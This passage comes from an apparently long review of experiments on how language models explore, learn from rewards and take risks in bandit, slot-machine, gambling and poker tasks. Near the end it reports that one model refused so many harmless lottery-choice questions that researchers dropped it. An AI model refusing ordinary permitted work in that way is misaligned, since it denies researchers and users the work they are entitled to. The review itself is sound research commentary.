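### Trouble reading the record

Some of these failures may have had little to do with exploration. GPT-4 picked the arm with the best average so far in only 52% of rounds with the basic prompt, but in 99% when the prompt contained a summary and nothing else changed. Apparently, it often failed to work out from the raw list which arm had the best average.

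Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested exploitation separately from exploration. They gave models a finished record with the same number of results for each of five arms and asked which arm had the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly, especially when the record was long or the averages were close. GPT-5-mini was right every time, so this step is no longer an obstacle in simple bandits.

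Language models still have trouble when payoffs depend on information that changes from round to round. In one such task, each button's payoff depended on numbers shown on a screen. Larger and newer models did better, but none beat linear regression, a basic statistical method, and GPT-4 outperformed an unaided GPT-5.2 when it could run Python code. In a version with verbal descriptions and payoffs that a straight line doesn't fit well, linear regression found the best action 70% of the time and still beat GPT-5.2. Models were more useful for narrowing a huge set of possible actions, such as titles for a scientific paper, to a few candidates for an ordinary bandit algorithm to try.

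*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) uses a game that separates gathering evidence from using it. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then says which one is different. Only the final answer counts, so no press earns a reward. The best possible strategy succeeds in 67.8% of games. People succeeded in about 61%, and GPT-5 mini, one of the best models, did about as well.

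Extended reasoning helped models use evidence much more than it helped them gather it. Across eight models, it reduced losses from poor final inferences by an average of 10.9 percentage points and losses from poorly chosen button presses by 3.0 points. Several models matched or beat people at inference, but all of them chose their presses less well than people did. A preference for immediate reward can't explain this, because the presses earned no reward. The best choice in this task is to press the available button most likely to be the odd one out, but GPT-5 without extended reasoning chose buttons almost regardless of the evidence.

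Reasoning also seems to change how models explore in ordinary bandits. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) separates directed exploration, which means trying an option because little is known about it, from random variation in choices. Enabling reasoning produced more directed exploration and less regret. But when payoffs changed during the game, even reasoning models did almost no directed exploration, while people coped well.

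### Training against greed

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied why Google's Gemma 2 models, which have 2, 9 or 27 billion parameters, explore poorly. With ten arms and 50 rounds, the two larger models tried about 65% of the arms when they wrote out their reasoning, and the smallest tried 40%. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. The models mostly stopped trying new arms after ten rounds, because they settled on the best of the few they had tried.

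The smallest model also tended to repeat the choices in its context. When one arm made up most of the context, the model picked that arm 96% of the time, even if its rewards were low. The largest model did so only 14% of the time, but it was still greedy. The models' written reasoning was correct in 87% of cases, yet 64% of the choices that followed correct reasoning were greedy.

Schmied and colleagues then trained the models with reinforcement learning on the rewards they earned in these games. The models explored more and had less regret, though they still didn't explore as well as they should have. Nie, Su and colleagues (2024), in *EVOLvE*, instead trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on records of UCB playing, much as in algorithm distillation. This relatively small model explored better than larger models without this training, and it approached UCB's performance on a film recommendation task.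 They also improved results by adding each arm's calculated average reward and exploration bonus to the prompt.

Another solution is to leave exploration to a separate algorithm. In *Large Language Model-Enhanced Multi-Armed Bandits*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the language model only to predict each arm's reward, and an ordinary bandit algorithm used the predictions to choose an arm. This worked better than asking the model to choose directly, especially when the descriptions of the arms contained no useful clues.

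Reinforcement learning can also make a model explore less. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) measured how much of an environment agents discovered in up to 100 steps when their only task was to explore it. Training Qwen3-4B to complete tasks reduced its average coverage from 28.5% to 18.8%. The Gemma result probably differs because the training rewarded something different, as was the case when Lin, Zhu and colleagues compared single-episode with three-episode training. In a bandit game, trying a new arm can lead to higher rewards later in the same game.

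### Better than people, but different

By 2025, leading models could beat people at some of these tasks. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models and 120 people the Iowa Gambling Task. Players draw cards from four decks, two of which offer larger immediate rewards than the others but earn less over time because of occasional penalties. All five models did better than the people, and four came close to UCB. Li and colleagues changed the wording and payoffs to make it harder for models to rely on published descriptions of the task.

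People chose the two good decks, which were worth the same in the long run, about equally often, but each language model favoured one. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the deck with rarer penalties, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 preferred the one with smaller, more frequent penalties. According to a learning model fitted to their choices, the language models retained more of their past outcomes than people did and chose the highest-valued deck more consistently. All except GPT-4o also reacted more strongly to penalties.

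Good performance can still depend on superficial features of a task. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested models on three arms with fixed, noiseless payoffs, so trying each arm once was enough to find the best. When the arms had random strings as names, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had about the same regret as UCB. When the worst arm was named "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Qwen3's regret rose from about 0.16 to between 0.71 and 0.90, on a scale where 1 means always choosing the worst arm. The open model OLMo 3.1 reached 1.00 in one scenario. Gemini was mostly unaffected by these names, but plausible clothing recommendations misled it.

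Names usually carry information, so trusting one isn't foolish. The mistake was failing to check it for a round or two. Studies of reward history should use arbitrary names, because otherwise a model can earn high rewards without having learned anything from those rewards.

### Unequal learning from good and bad surprises

Even a model that uses its rewards may give some of them more weight than others. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, play slot machines in four imaginary casinos. They then fitted its choices with a learner that has separate learning rates for good and bad surprises:

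V ← V + α⁺ δ if δ is positive, and V ← V + α⁻ δ if δ is negative

Here V is the machine's estimated value and δ is the prediction error. The best-fit learning rates were α⁺ = 0.87 and α⁻ = 0.10. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, one win at these rates raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.94. It then takes six losses in a row to bring the estimate back below 0.5.

Such a learner is also sensitive to the order of outcomes. The table compares it with the counting rule from the six-round example.

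| Results on one arm | Estimate from counting | Estimate with unequal rates |
|---|---|---|
| Win, loss, loss, loss | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Loss, loss, loss, win | 0.33 | 0.92 |

Over a long game, the estimate for an arm that pays with probability *p* averages

α⁺p / (α⁺p + α⁻(1 − p))

An arm that is rewarded 25% of the time would therefore look as if it were rewarded 74% of the time. If the learner valued an untried arm at 0.5, it would be unlikely to switch, however poor the environment.

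The asymmetry depended on who had made the choice. When the prompt also showed what the unchosen machine would have paid, the pattern reversed for that machine, with bad results counting for more than good ones. When the prompt attributed a choice to someone else, good and bad results had equal weight. In that experiment, the learning rates for the model's own choices were 0.35 for good results and 0.08 for bad ones. Schubert and colleagues call this confirmation bias, since the model learned most from results that supported its own decisions.

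Schubert and colleagues then trained a small transformer from scratch on such games. It earned more reward than either Claude or people, and its choices showed the same asymmetry. The researchers take this as evidence that unequal updating is rational in these tasks.

The result also gives a reason to doubt that the fitted learning rates describe beliefs at all. With fixed payoffs, an ideal learner gives wins and losses equal weight, but once it knows which machine is better, it should stop switching after a single loss. A model with constant learning rates and no term for repeating choices can fit this behaviour only with a low learning rate for losses. A tendency to repeat choices could also explain why the asymmetry disappeared for other people's choices, because the language model had no earlier choice of its own to repeat. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that some other process could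 produce the pattern.

### Values relative to the alternatives

In *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) found a different distortion, in which the value a model assigns to a reward depends on what the other option paid in the same round. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral on five bandit tasks. In one task, the models chose between slot machines in fixed pairs, with average payouts of $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. After every choice, the models received both machines' payouts. They then chose between the machines in every possible pairing, without further feedback.

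A player who knew the payouts would take the $21 machine over the $18 one. But the $18 machine had usually won its pair and the $21 machine had usually lost, so a player who remembered only wins and losses would take the $18 machine. Other choices also set a machine that had usually won its original pair against one that had usually lost. Across all such choices, including the original pairs, perfect play would pick the usual winner 62.5% of the time, but the models picked it 72% of the time. This rose to 93% when the prompt stated which machine had paid more in each round.

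The fitted learner values a reward as a mixture:

v = (1 − ω) × absolute value + ω × relative value

The absolute value is the reward rescaled to between 0 and 1 over the range of all rewards seen so far. The relative value is rescaled the same way within the current round, so with two machines it is 1 for the better result and 0 for the worse. Averaged over all the tasks and models, ω was 0.13 with neutral prompts and 0.26 with explicit comparisons. Even 0.13 is enough to reverse the choice above. On a range of $15 to $36, ignoring noise, the $18 machine has a value of 0.87 × 0.143 + 0.13, about 0.254, and the $21 machine has a value of 0.87 × 0.286, about 0.249.

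With neutral prompts, the bias was significant in only two of the five tasks. In an earlier paper, *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), Hayes and colleagues nearly eliminated it by telling the models to estimate each machine's expected payoff before choosing. The bias doesn't seem to come only from training models as assistants. Gemma 7B, which was trained only to predict text, chose the machine with the better relative record 91% of the time when the prompt included comparisons. The comparisons also raised the share of units in its last layer that tracked relative value from 3% to 72%, and lowered the share that tracked absolute value from 19% to 2%.

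Relative valuation makes an option look worse if it appeared alongside high-reward options. This is the opposite of the wheel-of-fortune bias, in which people with unstable moods preferred machines they had encountered after a win. But relative valuation compares a reward with another result from the same round, so the experiment doesn't show that a long run of good rewards makes later ones look smaller.

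### How models react to losses

Win-stay/lose-shift is a common, simple strategy in bandit games: repeat a choice after a win and change it after a loss. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, measured how closely language models followed each half of this rule. For each set-up, the models played 200 games of 100 rounds, choosing between two planets that might contain gold coins. They had to answer with a single letter, so they had no chance to reason. The table shows how often each model switched after a loss, at the least random output setting.

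| Model | Both planets pay 25% of the time | One pays 75%, the other 25% |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 10% |

The models stayed with the same planet after wins, but they nearly always stayed after losses too. In the poor environment, about 75 rounds in each game ended in a loss, and DeepSeek and Gemini would have switched after only about two of them. If a model had a 3% chance of switching after each loss, regardless of the length of the streak, it would stay through ten losses in a row 74% of the time. By then, an untried planet would almost certainly be the better choice. These averages don't show whether the models became more likely to switch as a losing streak went on.

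Rigidity did not reduce the models' reward when both planets were equally rewarding, but the models had no advance information that they were. When one planet was better, the models chose it at least 95% of the time at this setting. This was partly luck, because they almost always tried planet X first and X was the better one. Making the output more random did not produce sensible exploration. At the most random setting, Gemini switched after 51% of losses but also after 32% of wins, and its total reward fell from about 74 to 50.

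Wang and colleagues attribute the rigidity to low learning rates, between 0.09 and 0.33, and a strong tendency to pick the higher-valued option. The fitted strength of that tendency was at or near the maximum they allowed in almost every case. The learner they fitted had no separate term for repeating a choice, so the low learning rates may partly reflect habit, as with the asymmetry in Claude.

In other experiments, models responded more to recent results. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), models' choices matched a rule based on recent outcomes 78% to 91% of the time on average, well above the rate for people. No model consistently followed win-stay/lose-shift. A player who sticks with the usually better option will also often match such a rule, so high agreement doesn't prove that recent results drove the choices. Still, the gap between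 models and people on the same tasks suggests that rigidity isn't a fixed trait of language models.

The form of a loss might explain some of the difference. In the planet game, a loss meant finding nothing, whereas the Iowa Gambling Task, in which most models reacted strongly to losses, imposed explicit penalties. However, Claude 1.3 had a low learning rate for bad surprises even in games where a loss took away a point.

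### Raising or lowering every reward

Frequent losses usually mean both that the environment is poor and that the chosen arm is bad. Adding the same amount to every reward changes how good the environment is without changing the differences between arms. Austin and colleagues did this in their three-armed games, where the arms' average rewards were 75, 50 and 25 in one version and −25, −50 and −75 in the other. The best arm and the regret for each choice are therefore the same in both versions.

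Models tried more arms with negative rewards than with positive ones, except where they already tried all three with positive rewards. Negative rewards also reduced the models' preference for attractive names. Each condition had only ten games, and Austin and colleagues say they would need more to draw firm statistical conclusions.

To test whether the sign or the size of the reward mattered, the researchers showed models a single reward from the arm with the most attractive name, varied it from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1, and recorded whether the model then chose a different arm. For Qwen3 and OLMo, the probability of switching jumped when the reward fell below zero. Gemini showed this effect only in the clothing scenario with realistic product names. The size of the reward had no clear or consistent effect. If the models were responding to how rewarding the environment is in general, switching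 should have increased more gradually as the reward fell, so they seem to have treated zero as the boundary between good and bad results.

Austin and colleagues call this an expected-scale bias, which models may have learned from how rewards usually appear in text. Whether it is a mistake depends on what reward a model should predict for arms it hasn't tried. Suppose that prediction is 0 on average. The model should then try B if arm A gives −50, and stay with A if it gives 50. The better choice is the same even if the arms' rewards are partly correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the earlier formula for justified carry-over gives B an estimate of −25 in the first case and 25 in the second, so B is still better in the first case and A in the second.

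More exploration after negative rewards doesn't show that a model has become pessimistic about the environment. Pessimism about the untried arms would give it less reason to switch to them. The experiment can't measure such pessimism, because the model has to pick an arm however bad it expects them all to be.

Other studies varied the level of reward without isolating its effect on exploration. Schubert and colleagues used some games in which the two machines won with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, and others with 0.4 and 0.1. The gap was the same in both, but in their main analysis they fitted learning rates to both kinds of game together. In the planet games, models switched after a similar share of losses in the poorer and richer environments, but the gap between the planets also differed between those environments.

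An outside option would reveal a model's reward estimates for untried arms. Suppose A has returned −50, one round remains, and the model can take a guaranteed −20 instead of playing. If its estimate for B is still 0, it should try B. If the losses on A have lowered that estimate to −25, it should take the −20.

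## Risk taking after wins and losses

In a slot machine task that the player can leave at any time, stopping is an outside option that keeps the remaining money safe. The player also decides how much to stake, which was not a choice in the earlier bandit problems. A model that rarely changes arms after a loss might still change the size of its bets.

How a loss should affect the next bet depends on whether the player knows the odds. Suppose a win returns three times the stake, and the player estimates the chance of winning with the counting rule from the six-round example. Before the first round, the player expects each dollar staked to return 3 × 0.5 = $1.50 on average. One loss lowers that to 3 × 1/3 = $1.00, and a second lowers it to 3 × 1/4 = $0.75, so the player should then expect further bets to lose money. If the player already knows the odds, the results add no information about them,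 and the expected return stays the same. A win can therefore justify a larger bet when the odds are unknown, but a loss never raises the estimated return from an ordinary machine.

### A machine that loses money

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six language models play a slot machine, starting with $100. The machine paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so each dollar bet lost ten cents on average. The model could keep betting until it chose to stop or ran out of money. In half the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose any amount from $5 to $100. The researchers use "addiction" as a label for patterns of betting and do not claim that the models experience craving.

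The prompt listed the results of earlier rounds. The researchers also tested every combination of five optional additions, which gave 32 versions of the prompt. The additions were an instruction to set a target, an instruction to maximise reward, a hint about hidden patterns, the size of the payout and the chance of winning. Each model played 1,600 games with each kind of bet.

| Model | Bankrupt, fixed bets | Bankrupt, variable bets | Mean rounds, fixed bets | Mean rounds, variable bets |
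|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 5.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 9.0 | 28.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | 3.8 | 7.7 |

Every model went bankrupt more often when it chose its own bets than when bets were fixed at $10, but this is weak evidence of how the models reacted to losses. At $10 a bet, losing $100 takes at least ten rounds, and on average every model stopped sooner than that. A model that chose its own bets could lose everything in one round. About two-fifths of Gemini's bankruptcies came from a single large bet in the first round, before it had any result to react to.

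Ignorance of the odds explains only a small share of the bankruptcies. For four of the models, Lee and colleagues compared prompts that had the same number of additions. Bankruptcy rates were only 5 to 8 percentage points lower when the prompt stated both the payout and the chance of winning.

### When the ratio rises and the bet does not

Changes in bets between rounds give more direct evidence. Lee and colleagues measured each bet as a share of the model's balance. After one loss, this share rose by an average of 58% with variable bets and 10% with fixed bets. After one win, it rose by 28% with variable bets. With fixed bets, it could only fall after a win, and the researchers counted falls as zero.

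The trouble is that a loss shrinks the balance. A model that bets $20 out of $100, loses, and then bets $20 out of $80 has raised its ratio from 0.20 to 0.25. That is a 25% increase, although the stake is the same. The whole 10% rise in the fixed games is of this kind, since $10 is 10% of $100 but 11.1% of $90. In general, if a bet is a share *r* of the balance, losing it and repeating it raises the ratio by

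r / (1 − r)

Larger bets therefore produce larger rises in the ratio of bet to balance after a loss, even if the bet stays the same. Fixed bets were roughly a tenth of the balance, and variable bets averaged 19 percentage points more. Repeating a bet of 30% of the balance after a loss raises the ratio by 43%, which is most of the reported 58%.

Counting falls in bet size as zero also makes random variation look like escalation. For example, a player might start with $100, ignore all results and flip a coin before each round to choose between a $10 and a $30 bet. The four possible pairs of bets are then equally likely.

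| First bet, then second bet | Rise in ratio after a loss | Rise in ratio after a win |
|---|---|---|
| $10, then $10 | 11% | 0 (a fall) |
| $10, then $30 | 233% | 150% |
| $30, then $10 | 0 (a fall) | 0 (a fall) |
| $30, then $30 | 43% | 0 (a fall) |
| Average | 72% | 38% |

This player ignores wins and losses, yet its ratio rises more than the models' did after both, and about twice as much after a loss as after a win. The models probably weren't choosing bets by coin flip, but the 58% and 28% figures can't rule out that their bets varied regardless of wins and losses.

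Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio can rise mechanically, and they treat it as a measure of exposure to risk. Exposure matters because a model that keeps betting $20 as its money runs out risks a growing share of what it has left. Loss chasing is a stronger claim, that a player takes more risk to win back its losses. Testing it would require comparing dollar stakes after wins and after losses at the same balance.

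### The freedom to choose again

Variable betting differs from fixed betting in several ways, so Lee and colleagues ran another experiment on Llama that added one freedom at a time.

| Betting rule | Bankrupt | Bet again after first loss | Mean stake | Mean rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake fixed at $70 | 2% | 18% | $68 | 1.0 |
| Model picks one stake up to $70 and keeps it | 5% | 45% | $37 | 1.9 |
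| Model picks a stake up to $70 each round | 85% | 100% | $31 | 15.9 |
| Model picks a stake up to $100 each round | 80% | 100% | $31 | 15.1 |

Llama's bankruptcies jumped only when it could change its stake. Lee and colleagues conclude that variable betting causes bankruptcy by giving models the chance to chase losses. However, the table is better evidence of persistence than of chasing, because the two rules with the most bankruptcies also had the smallest average stakes, and the biggest change was that Llama never quit after its first loss. A player who never stops is almost certain to go bankrupt on this machine eventually, even if every bet is the same size.

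The rules also gave Llama different choices after a loss. Under the first rule, a model that had lost $70 could either stake its last $30 or stop, whereas with a revisable stake it could continue with a small bet. Some of the jump may therefore have occurred because fixed stakes made it easier to quit.

The effect also appeared in a separate test of three commercial models, which either bet a fixed amount every round or chose any amount up to it. At each of four limits from $10 to $70, the average bankruptcy rate was between 7 and 45 percentage points higher when the models chose. At the $70 limit, Gemini played in every game under both rules, so a refusal to start can't explain its result. It went bankrupt in 20% of games with the fixed bet and 62% when it chose its own, smaller bets. After a first loss, it bet again 57% of the time under the fixed rule and 98% when it could choose. This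 is solid evidence that being able to change the bet keeps some models playing a losing game for longer.

### Finding and changing the tendency to bet

Lee and colleagues also examined the internal activity of Llama and Gemma just before each decision. They used sparse autoencoders, which Demircan and colleagues also used to find prediction errors in a larger Llama. They used features from layer 22 to try to predict the share of its balance the model would bet, after removing what the balance and round number already predicted. On the slot machine, the features accounted for 17% of the remaining variation in Gemma and 11% in Llama. For the rise in the share bet after a loss, the figures were 6% in Gemma and 11% in Llama. These signals are too weak to predict individual bets well.

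Steering Gemma and Llama along the direction that these features defined did not change their bets, but steering along a second activation direction did. The researchers found this second direction by taking a model's average activations in rounds where it bet unusually much for its balance and round number, and subtracting its average activations in rounds where it bet unusually little. Adding the direction in six consecutive layers raised bets more than adding random directions of the same size. Removing it lowered Gemma's average bet from 6.6% of its balance to 2.8%, and Llama's from 21.1% to 15.9%.

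Lee and colleagues conclude that the direction that predicts risk taking differs from the one that controls it, but one of their own checks weakens this conclusion. When they fitted the same predictor to Gemma's raw activity instead of the sparse features, steering along the resulting direction did change its bets, from 3.4% of the balance at one setting to 20.6% at another. The first direction's failure to change bets may therefore be due more to the sparse features than to how Gemma works.

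The evidence for a link to past results is also weak. Adding the second direction raised Gemma's bets somewhat more after losses than after wins. But the researchers built that direction from bet sizes, so it shows that the model has an internal tendency to bet heavily that affects its choices. Linking this tendency to reward history would require showing that a loss itself moves the model's activity along the same direction.

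### Open and settled losses

Studies had long disagreed about whether people take more or less risk after a loss. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) reports that work by the economist Alex Imas resolved much of the disagreement by separating paper losses from settled ones. People took more risk after a paper loss, such as a fall in the price of a share they still held, and less after a settled loss, once the money had left their account, a difference known as the realization effect.

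The usual explanation is that people judge an open loss together with the next gamble. Suppose a gain of *x* feels like √x and a loss of *x* feels like −2√x. Someone who has lost $100 can toss a fair coin to win or lose another $100. If the loss is open, the toss ends at either $0 or −$200, with an average value of −14.1. Declining leaves them at −$100, which has a value of −20, so they prefer to toss. If the loss is settled, they count from zero again, and the toss ends at either +$100 or −$100. Its average value is −5, which is worse than the 0 from declining.

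The break-even effect is the pull towards a gamble that could wipe out a loss. The house-money effect is a greater willingness to gamble after a gain, as if the winnings weren't quite the player's own. In the same example, an open gain of $100 makes the toss less unattractive, but it is still worth 2.9 less than declining, compared with 5 less from a fresh start.

Walsh and Barkett wrote short scenarios with open or settled gains and losses of various sizes. They asked several language models for a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and for a preferred level of slot-machine risk from 1 to 5. They collected 53,547 usable wagers. Compared with an open account that was even, large open losses raised wagers, as the break-even effect predicts, but small open losses lowered them. Open gains also lowered wagers, contrary to the house-money effect, but raised the preferred level of risk.

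The models differed most clearly from people after settled losses. They wagered more after larger settled losses than after a small one, whereas people become more cautious. The main comparisons show this difference, but they used different baselines for open and settled outcomes, so they don't directly measure what happens when the same loss changes from open to settled.

The researchers then tested whether internal activity in Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, distinguished settled outcomes from open ones. They averaged the activity in layer 18 over 756 matched pairs of scenarios and subtracted the average for open outcomes from the average for settled ones. The resulting direction also separated open from settled outcomes in new scenarios, including some written by a different language model.

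That information did not seem to control its wagers. Steering towards "settled" raised the average wager by 7 to 15 francs, depending on the strength, and steering towards "open" raised it by 12. The median change was zero in every case. If this direction controlled risk taking, steering towards its two ends should have had opposite effects.

This was a hard test for such a small model. When Walsh and Barkett asked Gemma directly whether an outcome was open or settled, it answered correctly only about 52% of the time, close to guessing. Some of those prompts mistakenly repeated the instruction, which may have lowered its accuracy. Still, a model that can barely use a distinction when asked directly is unlikely to use it when betting. A more capable model might, but this experiment can't establish that.

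*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that, in trading simulations, agents built on language models were more likely to sell assets with a paper gain than assets with a paper loss. In people, this pattern is called the disposition effect. It fits the break-even effect better than the house-money effect, because the trader keeps the risky position after a loss and gives it up after a gain. The pattern remained when the analysis adjusted for the prices the agents expected.

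That adjustment matters because the asset's true value was constant and known to everyone. An asset that shows a profit is more likely to have risen above its true value, which is a good reason to sell it. The result suggests a bias only to the extent that the agents' stated expectations reflected this reason.

### Targets, imitation and attitudes to risk

A model that is trying to reach a target can raise its bets after a loss without any change in its attitude to risk. On the slot machine, a winning bet adds twice the stake to the balance, so a player with $100 and a target of $130 can reach the target in one win by betting $15. If it loses, it has $85 and must bet $22.50, which is 50% more, to reach the target in one win. If it wins, it has reached the target and should stop.

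In a second game, Lee and colleagues found good evidence that targets matter. The models could take their money and leave, or choose among three gambles with different spreads of outcomes, all of which lost money on average. Telling the models to set their own target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. If we count only goals that the models stated outright, they raised their target during play in 25% to 37% of games with this instruction, and almost never without it. In one game, GPT-4o-mini had doubled its money to $200 and then aimed for at least $500. In another, it was down to $70, cited "the need to recover from the previous loss" and set a target of $100, its starting amount.

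Pursuit of a target doesn't explain all of the results. The instruction raised bankruptcy by an average of 24.5 percentage points in the four commercial models, but by only 2 points in Llama and Gemma, an increase that could be due to chance. Llama was also the model that variable betting affected most. Its long games must have had some other cause, unless it was following a target without being told to.

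The goal stated in the prompt may affect a model's risk taking more than its past wins and losses do. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026), GPT-4.1 played slot machines as a rich, middle-income or poor person. The rich character had $10,000 and instructions to preserve it, and averaged 1.1 rounds. The poor character had $50 and instructions to take calculated risks to improve its situation, and averaged 37.4 rounds out of a maximum of 50. The poor character's estimate of the risk hardly changed as results came in. Dubedy varied the balance and the goal together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but such a large difference is hard to explain as a reaction to wins and losses.

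Imitation is another possible explanation, since language models' training data includes many stories about gamblers who try to win their money back. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) described people's choices to GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B and then offered the models similar choices. The models copied loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, even when the text called it a bias. When the prompt contained a scientific report, a stronger bias in the report predicted a stronger bias in the model.

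Other results count against simple copying. Lee and colleagues gave models a prompt containing a sample game in which the player either bet cautiously or kept raising the stakes. Across three commercial models, the escalating example clearly increased bankruptcy in only one of six comparisons, in which Gemini's rate rose from 21% to 52%. Even that difference may partly reflect a mistake in the examples, which overstated the balance after a win and so made escalation look more profitable. Llama and Gemma behaved almost the same after either example. The models Walsh and Barkett tested also failed to reproduce the human response to settled losses. But a sample game in the prompt is a poor substitute for what a model learned in training, so models may plausibly still be imitating gambling stories.

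The third explanation is that losses change a model's attitude to risk in general. If so, the change should also appear in other gambles. Lee and colleagues' second game is well suited to testing this because its gambles had the same average loss per dollar but different spreads. However, they compared different prompts, not rounds after wins with rounds after losses.

The steering results give some reason to doubt that Gemma has a single appetite for risk. Adding the direction that raised its slot-machine bets made it choose risky options less often in the second game, and adding the direction for risky choices in that game lowered its slot-machine bets. A single appetite for risk should have raised both kinds of risk taking. The researchers had predicted both results from the angle between the two directions. They had only three random directions for comparison in each game, so the sizes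 of these effects are uncertain.

Much of the betting may have happened simply because the models didn't act on the expected value. When Lee and colleagues told the models that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once is the best choice by expected value, bankruptcy with variable bets fell from 32% to 2% in Gemini, from 15% to 0% in Gemma and from 82% to 47% in Llama. The models may partly have been following a strong hint to stop. Even so, a firm preference for risk should have been harder to remove with one instruction.

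These explanations would be easier to separate if only the record differed and the odds, current balance and target stayed the same. One record could show a rise from $60 to $80, and another a fall from $100 to $80. A player who wanted only to reach the target, or to maximise expected value, would bet the same in both cases. A player who wanted to get back to its starting balance would bet more after the fall.

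### Newer models

The six models in the gambling study date from 2024 and 2025, and most were small or inexpensive versions. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 4B are also old by late-2026 standards. Their behaviour on a slot machine is weak evidence about current models.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, asked models to choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount, which rose in steps of one token until the model switched to it. GPT-4.1 switched at about 7.6 tokens, well below the gamble's average payoff of 10, so it gave up some expected reward to avoid risk. GPT-5.6 switched at about 9.5, which counts as risk neutral given the one-token steps. Newer models also gave more consistent answers when the wording changed, apparently because they compared expected values and ignored other details. Claude Opus 5 was an exception, being more cautious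 and more sensitive to the situation. Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused so many of the questions that the researchers left it out of their main analysis.

Only two of this benchmark's 31 prompt variations described a past outcome. They told the model that it had chosen the sure option or the gamble last time and that "it worked out well". No variation described a loss. Across the variations, the switching point moved by at most 0.001 tokens in GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and by 0.9 tokens in Opus 5. But these figures leave out the fifth of the results that varied most, which could include those about past success. A sentence about one good outcome is also much weaker than a long record of wins or losses.

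A model that reliably compares expected values should leave a losing slot machine at once when the prompt states the odds. If the prompt doesn't state them, the model has to learn them from its results, so its bets should depend on its history. The benchmark gave the odds every time, so it can't show whether newer models learn them well or overreact to a few losses.

A smaller balance can also change behaviour without any losses. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models play poker. Most models played more cautiously when given fewer chips than the other players. They had not lost those chips, so they were responding to their current balance and not to reward history. A model that had lost chips in play might become cautious for the same reason,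 and an experimenter who didn't control for the balance could mistake that for an effect of losing.

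## Signals in language models of how well things are going

A model's bets can change after losses for many reasons, so it is hard to tell from the bets alone how the losses affected the model. Researchers can also look for a signal that rises when things go well for the model and falls when they go badly, as mood does in Eldar and Niv's equations. If such a signal built up over many outcomes and also influenced unrelated tasks, a losing run could cause a global shift in behaviour. Researchers have looked for it in models' internal activity and in the happiness ratings models give when asked.

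### Reported happiness

The happiness equation that psychologists fit to people also fits the ratings of some language models. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a gambling task and compared them with 747 people. Each session began with 500 points and lasted 90 rounds. Each round, the player chose between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, then learned the result. Every two or three rounds, the player rated its current happiness from 0 to 100. Each model completed 30 sessions.

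The equation is the one described earlier for human mood, without the term for steady drift. It models happiness as a baseline plus a weighted sum of sure rewards, expected values and prediction errors, with older rounds counting for less. The average fit across models and people was 0.65, where 1 is perfect. The three weights did not differ significantly from people's in any model, but the baseline was higher in every model.

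The parameter γ determines how long an outcome keeps its influence. Wang and colleagues call it the decay parameter, although a higher value means slower decay. An outcome from five rounds ago keeps γ⁵ of its original weight, which is 3% if γ is 0.5 and 59% if γ is 0.9. Over a long session, the latest outcome has half of the total weight if γ is 0.5 and a tenth if γ is 0.9. The fitted γ was higher in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5, and higher still in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both above the human level. The newer models' ratings therefore depended on a longer stretch of past outcomes.

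A model could produce this apparent accumulation, and so appear to have a long emotional memory, without adding up its outcomes. It would need only the latest result and its last rating, if that rating is still in its context. Suppose it makes each new rating by keeping 90% of the last rating's distance from the baseline and adjusting for the latest result. The previous result then counts 0.9 times as much as the latest, the one before that 0.81 times as much, and so on, which is exactly the equation with γ = 0.9.

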